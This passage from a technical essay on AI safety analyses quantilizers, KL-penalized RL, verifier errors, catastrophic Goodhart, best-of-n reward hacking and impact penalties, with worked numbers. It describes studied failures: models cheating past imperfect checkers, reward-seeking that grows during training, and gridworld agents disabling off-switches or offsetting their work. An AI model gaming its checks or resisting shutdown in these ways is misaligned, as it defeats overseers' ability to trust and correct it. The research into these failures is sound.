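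Pass-or-fail rewards are a more interesting case because developers now train many models on mathematics and code with automatic checks. With these rewards, tilting multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the passing answers keep their proportions. Suppose a base model passes 20% of the time and one in twenty of those passes is a cheat, which makes cheating 1% of all answers. The tilted model then cheats at most 5% of the time, however weak the penalty. As the penalty approaches zero, the model becomes exactly a 0.2-quantilizer in the limit, so the accidental reading is correct here. Training can make any answer at most five times as likely in this example, but that cap loosens as problems get harder. It is 10,000 on a problem that the base model passes once in 10,000 tries.

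*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this kind of training when the checker accepts some wrong answers. In its model of learning by small gradient steps, the share of cheats among passing answers can grow, so the fixed proportions hold at the ideal optimum but not along every path toward it. A limit on KL divergence wouldn't reliably keep cheating rare either. In the catastrophe example, a limit of 2.30 nats allowed the probability of catastrophe to rise from a base rate of one in 10,000 to 0.32.

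Several rounds of training weaken every version of the guarantee. With β = 4.34, one round held the catastrophe's probability to 0.001. If the training is repeated with the same reward, each time penalizing distance from the latest model, every round multiplies the catastrophe's odds by ten. Its probability is 0.09 after three rounds and 0.5 after four. Repeated quantilizing weakens the cap in the same way. A developer who wants the original guarantee has to measure every round against the original base distribution.

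A KL penalty has a guarantee of its own. A commenter on *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* observed that nearly every sensible regularizer is optimal for some worst-case problem, so what matters is which problem one faces. For the KL penalty, a standard inequality gives, for any cost c,

E_π[c] ≤ β·KL(π‖b) + β·ln E_b[e^(c/β)]

Taylor's quantilizer bound uses the average cost under the base distribution. The bound for regularized training uses the average of the cost's exponential, so severe harms must be exponentially rare before the penalty offers much protection. With β = 1, a harm of size 10 must have a probability well below 1 in 22,000 under the base distribution. A designer who knows only that the base distribution causes little harm on average can therefore use the quantilizer bound but not the one for regularized training.

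Neither bound lets a designer make the trained system safer than the base distribution. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the checker's verdicts and the training record can guarantee less cheating without also risking fewer correct answers, because the record does not determine which passing answers are wrong. They recommend auditing some accepted answers. A quantilizer has the same limitation because it too uses only a base distribution and a proxy reward. It can keep a one-in-10,000 catastrophe from becoming more common than one in 1,000, but making it rarer than one in 10,000 requires information about which actions are catastrophic.

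## Testing whether real training fits the quantilizer picture

A quantilizer's cost bound and the weaker bound for KL-penalized training both hold only under certain conditions. The claim that ordinary training already works like a quantilizer is about existing systems, so testing it means checking whether those systems meet the conditions. The conditions are that developers penalize distance from a fixed reference model, that training comes close to the optimum of the penalized objective, that the reference model is safe, and that the proxy reward's errors are of a kind the penalty can limit.

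### Is there a penalty, and against what?

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) stated that every cutting-edge language model at the time was KL-regularized to a base model that only predicts text. Recipes from 2026 differ, and Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on the training that follows a model's initial training on text, describes how the penalty has shrunk. In 2019, the first team to train language models on human feedback chose a target divergence and used a feedback rule to adjust β by at most 2% per update to keep the divergence near that target. Later teams mostly settled on a small fixed β, and many of those training reasoning models against automatic checkers dropped the penalty.

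GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty from the open-weight model's training "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own team tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. These teams all publish their methods, and laboratories that don't may train their models differently.

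Long tasks are one reason for the change. An agent may take more than 20 turns on a task, and by the time its record reaches the training process, the model being trained may no longer match the copy that produced the record. The TMax runs showed no instability below 5 turns and increasing instability beyond 10. Developers now mainly guard against this mismatch, which they do by ignoring the training signal from tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. This controls the updates, but the copy that produces the records is also updated during training, so the rule doesn't limit the model's total distance from its starting point.

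A developer who keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference to a recent checkpoint lets drift build up too, as in the repeated rounds of the catastrophe example. At the optimum, k rounds with penalty weight β end at the same policy as one round with weight β/k. This is what happens on the video site with β = 3:

| Round | Share of outrage clips | KL from the previous round's policy (nats) | KL from the editors' mix (nats) |
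|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 1.83 |

Each round moves at most 0.17 nats from the one before, and the four moves sum to 0.48. The final distance from the editors' mix is almost four times that sum, because KL divergences along a path don't add up to the divergence between its ends. A training log that recorded only the distance from the current reference would show only small divergences.

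The comparison with quantilizers can still hold when training drops the penalty. With pass-or-fail rewards, as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches one that keeps the base model's passing answers in their original proportions, which is a quantilizer. With no penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that always cheats, so the result depends on how the model learns. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that, among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends toward those closest to the original model. If training reached exactly the closest solution, the result would still be a quantilizer, because the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base among those that always pass is the base model restricted to its passing answers.

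The evidence doesn't go that far. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence from the original model to the trained one, and it predicted very well how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). But this divergence averages over what the original model tends to do, so actions that model almost never takes have little effect on it. With a limit of 2.30 nats in this direction, training could raise the probability of the one-in-10,000 catastrophe to 0.90, while the same limit in the usual direction would hold it to 0.32. In Moya and colleagues' model of gradual learning, the share of cheats among passing answers can also grow. A developer could check for this by sampling many answers to the same problems before and after training and comparing the share of passing answers that are cheats.

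Lambert justifies giving the penalty a smaller role by arguing that automatic checkers are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. That may well be true of average performance, but it is a reason to trust the reward more, whereas quantilizers were designed to need less trust in it.

### Does training reach the stated optimum?

Where developers do use a penalty, the best-known evidence on its effect comes from a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Adding a KL penalty left the relation between divergence and gold score unchanged, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. The researchers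 warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

The result counts against a stronger version of the quantilizer picture, in which the penalty makes a given amount of drift safer. In these experiments the penalty only reduced the drift. The result doesn't show that training misses its optimum. That optimum, the tilted distribution, maximizes proxy reward at a given divergence, and there is no general reason for it to earn more gold reward than other policies at the same divergence.

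Cohen and colleagues had trouble getting a fixed penalty to do even that. When their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They eventually built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget.

Another reason why training might miss the stated optimum lies in the code. Developers can't sum over every possible reply, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. A popular estimator, known as k3, computes ρ − 1 − ln ρ for each sample, where ρ = b(a)/π(a). Its average is exactly the KL divergence, because ρ averages 1 under the policy. But training follows a gradient, and if the code differentiates this formula directly, the penalty pushes back on an action with strength

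1 − b(a)/π(a)  instead of  ln( π(a)/b(a) )

The two nearly agree while the policy stays close to the base. They are 0.091 and 0.095 for an action that has become 1.1 times as likely, but 0.999 and 6.9 for one that has become 1,000 times as likely. The first can never exceed 1. The optimum also changes, to π(a) = β·b(a)/(λ − r(a)), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the catastrophe example, the intended penalty with β = 4.34 held the probability of catastrophe to 0.001. Under the altered gradient, the same β allows a probability of 0.57. An auditor therefore can't infer the policy from "KL penalty, β = 4.34" in a recipe without also reading the code.

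Even the intended optimum may not resemble the mild adjustment that the quantilizer picture suggests. Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed β in open-instruct, a public training codebase. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and enter the objective unscaled, the optimum multiplies an answer's odds relative to one that scores 0.5 lower by about 22,000. A good but unusual answer stays rare next to common ones that score the same. At this setting the objective itself favors concentration, so when a trained model gives nearly the same few answers every time, it can be a sign that training is getting close to the optimum rather than going wrong.

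### When the reference is only a prediction of people

A language model's base distribution imitates what people write, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitation of trustworthy people may not deserve the same trust.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training a model to predict people keeps the divergence from the people to the model small, but this doesn't limit how far an agent near the model can be from the people. Suppose the editors never show a certain clip, and a model that imitates them shows it once in 200 visits. The divergence from the editors to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the editors.

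Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, a weighted mixture of every computer program that might be producing the demonstrators' behavior. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. Any program in the mixture can be altered by adding an instruction to switch, once event E happens, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Until E happens, the altered program predicts everything as well as the original, so its weight doesn't fall relative to the original's. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the altered programs together keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. An agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to that policy, adding at most roughly Δ·ln 2 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it runs afterwards.

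The addition has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good policies. The reward can be very simple to describe, even if the behavior it leads to is not. If all this took 1,000 bits, the switch would use up to 693 nats of the KL budget. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token accumulates that much in about 70,000 tokens, and agents on long tasks can produce far more. A quantilizer instead caps the density ratio of the agent's whole course of action. If the imitator gives the switch a probability near 2^(−1000), a 0.1-quantilizer can make it at most ten times as likely, which is still negligible. So an imperfect imitator is a much bigger problem for a KL budget than for a quantilizer.

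More demonstrations hardly help, because their number doesn't appear in the bound. They matter only because the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Developers of self-driving cars have had this problem in practice, since even enormous datasets leave out road conditions that turn up later.

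The theorem is about an uncomputable predictor, so the team also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, then a near-state-of-the-art language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was a small classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The agent's KL budget relative to Mixtral was 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token transcript.

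With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the transcript. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or make the student's silence certain, but the teacher still used nearly all of it shifting toward the same behavior. GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%.

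In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though less divergence was allowed per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence. A cumulative limit is hard to maintain in an agent that runs for days, and the recipes that Lambert describes don't include one.

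The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a small divergence budget can redirect a predictive model into a simple pattern, which the agent can then follow with almost no further divergence. It doesn't show that the best policies for the reward are simple because they are the best, which the theorem also relies on. Cohen and colleagues reason that a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student. That seems right, but they did not count such conversations in Mixtral's training data.

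Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that still has substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses about the editors remain equally likely:

| | News | Cooking | Outrage | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
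| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrators do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrators. The same is true of a quantilizer's cap, since a policy that makes an action at most ten times as likely as the imitator does also makes it at most ten times as likely as the demonstrators do. The agent sometimes has to ask a person what to do, but the probability of asking declines, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite.

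Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also expect the method to limit how far an agent can surpass its demonstrators.

### How wrong the reward can be

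A proxy reward can be wrong by a little on many outputs or by an enormous amount on a few. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference determines whether a KL penalty can work. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) for t > 0. Incomes and stock market returns are familiar examples, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

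When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. The construction gives the outputs that score above a threshold t a total probability of 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward for every t in the table below. How far the policy moves from the base model depends on how rare those outputs are under the base model.

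| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if the base probability is 1/t³ | KL cost if the base probability is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the heavy-tailed column, the KL divergence from the base model falls toward zero, so the policy can raise the probability of high-scoring outputs to 10/t or 1,000/t, while in the light-tailed column the divergence stays near 1 nat. A quantilizer's cap would block the heavy-tailed policy, because at t = 1,000 that policy makes the high-scoring outputs a million times as likely as they are under the base model.

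Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization leaves the true value no higher than the base model's, whether or not it causes a disaster. They found the same pattern when a policy keeps outputs above a threshold and discards the rest, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true value explain nearly all the high scores, and the average true value returns to the base model's level. The cap limits the harm a quantilizer can do, but it doesn't make optimizing such a proxy beneficial.

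Optimization works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then makes the average true value of the outputs grow without limit. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error is always light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but is nonzero only for mediocre outputs. The outputs with the highest proxy scores are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, so strong optimization doesn't increase the true value.

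To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, far too little to make it worthwhile for the policy.

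This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but a sample of 30,000 provides little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. If reward models do have light tails, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think it is probably dependence, meaning that whatever earns an output an undeserved score also tends to make it worse. In that case, the worry behind the quantilizer picture is right, but neither the tail nor the KL divergence measures the problem.

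Automatic checkers that give a reward of 0 or 1 can't produce a heavy tail, so this form of catastrophic Goodhart can't arise. The problem is instead which wrong answers the checker accepts. Clipping other rewards to a fixed range also removes the heavy tail, but it can still cause harm. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

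### Turning the picture back into a design

Since real training meets the conditions unevenly, an engineer might prefer a procedure that meets them by construction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called hedging, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts how the model selects among its own samples.

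Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so one can replace each proxy score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1. Let R(u) be the average true reward of outputs at that percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of R(u), weighted by the density n·u^(n−1). Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, this expected reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is the "hacking threshold", and n should not go above it.

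For example, suppose R(u) = u − u^10, so that true reward rises with the proxy for most outputs but falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward is 9n/((n+1)(n+10)), which peaks at n = √10. A single sample averages 0.41, best-of-3 0.52, best-of-10 0.41 and best-of-100 0.08. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement as n increased.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose choosing the number of samples at random, as 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. When rewards are uniform, this "best-of-Poisson" method comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. It also caps each output's probability at μ + 1 times its original value. A developer could use it to try many strengths of optimization without training a new model for each.

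Finding the threshold requires some examples scored by the true reward, or at least by a better and more expensive judge. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of responses. Soft best-of-n, with a well-tuned preference for high scores, then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward when hacking appeared, but when the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was to use the model's outputs without selecting among them.

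Hedging improves average performance by using some knowledge of the true reward, which the quantilizer's guarantee didn't need. The calibration can't detect a disaster that never appears among the scored examples, so the designer still depends on the cap to guard against one. The peak is only a reason to keep n small when the proxy is poor.

### A rival description of what training selects

The tilted distribution and the quantilizer both describe training as reweighting the possible answers to a given prompt. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on one task can change its answers on another. A reweighting formula for the first task doesn't describe this effect.

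Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors, instead examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework called trait selection decomposition to measure the training pressures responsible. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. One of the framework's predictions is that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

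The two descriptions agree in simple cases. In the tilted distribution, as 1/β increases, the share of outputs with a given trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward, so a trait spreads if the outputs that have it score above average. The descriptions differ when a trait helps a little in each of many environments. In the quantilizer picture, a trait that is rare in the base model stays fairly rare on any prompt where the cap is low. *Physics of RL*, however, a forum post, presents a toy model in which making reward-seeking reasoning rarer at the start doesn't prevent it from dominating after training, provided that the training becomes diverse enough to compensate.

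Evidence from trained models is mixed. In the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, the tendency to side with the grader grew sharply between an early and a late checkpoint, which fits an account based on traits. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and did not replicate the effect. This makes it harder to treat growing reward-seeking as a general consequence of this kind of training, though a null result on one other model doesn't overturn the o3 finding.

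Researchers could distinguish between the descriptions more clearly by training one copy of a model on a single kind of task and another on many kinds, with the same computing power, then measuring reward-seeking on tasks neither copy has seen. If training reweights answers prompt by prompt, there is no reason to expect reward-seeking to change in either copy, whereas if training selects for traits, reward-seeking should increase more in the copy with the more varied training.

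## Using an impact measure as a penalty

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world. It applies to outcomes, whereas a quantilizer keeps the agent's choices close to a trusted distribution over actions. Unlike a path-specific objective, an impact penalty discourages influence even when it is only a side effect.

An impact penalty is appealing because designers don't have to list everything the agent mustn't break. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that discouraging large changes in general might at least limit incidental harm, and noted that this requires defining a baseline for measuring change. People may also agree more readily about the size of a change than about its value. For example, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) observes that people with opposite politics can agree that an invasion is a major event but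 disagree about whether it is good.

### Building the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state that follows the agent's action, s′_{t+1} is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between the two states, and β is the weight on the penalty. Unlike a flat ban on irreversible changes, a weighted penalty allows changes that the task requires. A large enough reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

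Designers have mostly chosen among three baselines.

| Baseline | Comparison state |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action |

The choice of deviation measure is separate from the choice of baseline. An obvious candidate is unreachability, which measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state, unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′). This measure is flawed because it reaches its maximum of 1 as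 soon as return becomes impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The penalty is the average, over all states x, of how much less reachable x is from the current state than from the baseline. Breaking a second vase adds to the penalty because it puts more states out of reach.

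Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized the idea as attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, and V_i(s) is the most reward of type i that the agent could earn starting from s:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_i | V_i(s′) − V_i(s) |

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the one the designers really want. Turner and colleagues expected that the ability to achieve one goal would go along with the ability to achieve many others. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designers want.

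Both measures have the form

d(s; s′) = Σ_i w_i · f( V_i(s′) − V_i(s) )

In relative reachability, each V_i is the reachability of one state, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. In AUP, each V_i is an attainable reward, and f is the absolute value. A designer can also use either f with either measure, for example to make AUP count only losses.

### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot has two auxiliary values. A shortcut earns a task reward of 1 but lowers one of these values from 8 to 2 and leaves the other alone, so the mean change is (6 + 0)/2 = 3. A detour earns 0.6 with a mean change of 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, the robot takes the detour:

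| Action | Task reward | Mean change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

If the shortcut instead raised the value by 6, from 8 to 14, the absolute change would be the same, so the total would still be −0.5 and the robot would still take the detour. A penalty that counted only losses would be zero in this case, and the robot would take the shortcut for a total of 1.

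Turner and colleagues deliberately penalized gains in an agent's ability to earn auxiliary reward, as well as losses, so that the penalty would cover disabling an off switch. If an agent is about to be switched off, doing nothing leaves it unable to earn any auxiliary reward, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that action. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

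The weight matters as much as the formula. In this example, the detour is the best option for any weight between 1/7 and 3. But if the detour's mean change were 1.9, the robot wouldn't choose it at any weight. It would take the damaging shortcut at weights below 1/3 and do nothing at weights above 1/3. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that this can take an agent directly from idle to unsafe, as it would if the detour's mean change were 1.9.

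### Penalties that cause harm

Krakovna and colleagues tested the choices in gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes. A hidden performance score recorded what the designers cared about, with 1 for the best behavior and 0 for the unsafe one. These are the results for discounted relative reachability over 20 random seeds:

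| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the dish is irreversible, so under the starting-state baseline the agent takes it off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt. The vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

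The agent with no penalty behaved well in both environments, so the penalty caused the bad behavior. Neither problem is visible when the formula is only used as a measurement, because the world with an intact vase does differ from the world without the agent. The problems appear when an agent can raise its reward by shrinking that difference.

The penalty did help in Box, where the quickest route pushes a box into a corner permanently. For all three results, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and picked the one with the highest hidden score. This shows that a suitable weight exists, but a designer who can't see the hidden score may not find it.

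The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, because the agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it. Turner and colleagues combined this baseline with the absolute-value penalty and 30 random auxiliary rewards, and the agent behaved as intended in all five gridworlds. It misbehaved when a single component was changed. With the starting-state baseline, it interfered with a moving pallet and disabled an off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it offset its own work, and with a penalty on losses alone, it disabled the off-switch. In a version that learned without a model of its environment, as few as five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the hypothesis that attainable values change together.

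That version failed the off-switch test, and any one-step comparison has the same problem. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing, which makes the real change 250. An inaction rollout fixes this. The agent uses a model to predict what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps, both after the action and after the baseline, and compares the results.

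### When the agent should undo its work

Inaction rollouts catch many delayed effects but give the agent no reason to prevent one it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and from then on the default outcome is a broken vase, so it gains nothing by closing the door. If the penalty uses absolute changes, the agent is even penalized for closing it, because saving the vase departs from the default.

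Undoing an effect is therefore sometimes right. In the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Krakovna explained that it depends on whether the effect is part of the objective. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it afterwards, but rescuing the vase is the task itself, so the agent should not undo it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either. Krakovna suggested returning to the inaction baseline, which makes closing the door worthwhile, and changing the task reward so that the agent receives it in every state where the task is still done. The agent would then stop receiving the reward if it put the vase back on the belt.

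Lindner and colleagues don't think this fully solves the problem. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to make it ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a new reason to avoid being switched off, the behavior that the absolute-value penalty was supposed to prevent. The fix works in the example of the vase on the belt, but nobody has shown that it works in general.

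The protection against interference has firmer support. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. For each goal state, let n be the number of steps needed to reach it from the agent's current state and n′ the number needed from the baseline state. In a deterministic world, the agent's reward for that goal is proportional to

γ^max(n, n′)

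To test for interference, they remove the task reward and check whether following the default is still optimal. It is, because the default earns exactly γ^n′ for each goal, and no policy can earn more, since max(n, n′) is never less than n′.

The proof covers only deterministic worlds. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent shouldn't interfere on those visits and shouldn't break the vase on the others, so the right comparison depends on what the visitor was going to do on that particular visit. As with path-specific objectives, designers can generally make that comparison only in a simulation.

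In Sushi, an exact version of the method interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. A version that approximated the calculation with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. On a harder puzzle with three boxes, too large for the exact version, the approximate version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. The weight was set to the highest value that still let the agent do its task, a rule that doesn't require the hidden score.

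All of this assumes that the default is harmless. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. A stepwise penalty wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee on the seats, because the spill changes nothing compared with a crash. Someone who knows the task has to supply a better default, such as following the road.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. Its developers thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. The exact form of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and SafeLife has billions of states.

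*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) showed that AUP could work there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number served as the auxiliary reward, although it was unrelated to the task. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, and trained on the penalized task for the rest of its five million steps. It earned task reward by building patterns of gray cells or removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed green cells, which the task reward ignored. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, with no penalty.

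| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

This was good evidence for 2020 that the method could work outside toy gridworlds, but Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and the benefit varied a lot between tasks. A cruder penalty on any cell that differed from its starting value prevented more side effects on two of the three tasks where no new cells appeared at random, though it earned less reward. Where new cells did appear at random, agents trained with this penalty usually earned no reward. Lindner and colleagues later made the general point that in a chaotic world almost any action changes almost everything,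 so a penalty on raw change mostly teaches the agent to do nothing.

The agent's behavior under AUP also depended on the penalty's weight, which the main runs raised gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May, do away with the fixed weight. Their method takes AUP's penalty and replaces the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other source of numbers. From a list of candidates, the system picks the action a with the highest value of

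U(s, a) − λ_t · Σ_i | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |

where U is the main agent's own score, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a safe fallback such as deferring to a person. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05, one violation raises the weight as much as 19 safe steps lower it.

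The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After T steps, the average loss exceeds α by exactly (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT), so it can stay well above α only if the weight keeps climbing. But above some finite level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any advantage in U and the system always chooses the fallback. By assumption the fallback causes no loss, so the weight comes back down. It never exceeds λ̄ + η, which gives

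average loss ≤ α + ( (λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1 ) / T

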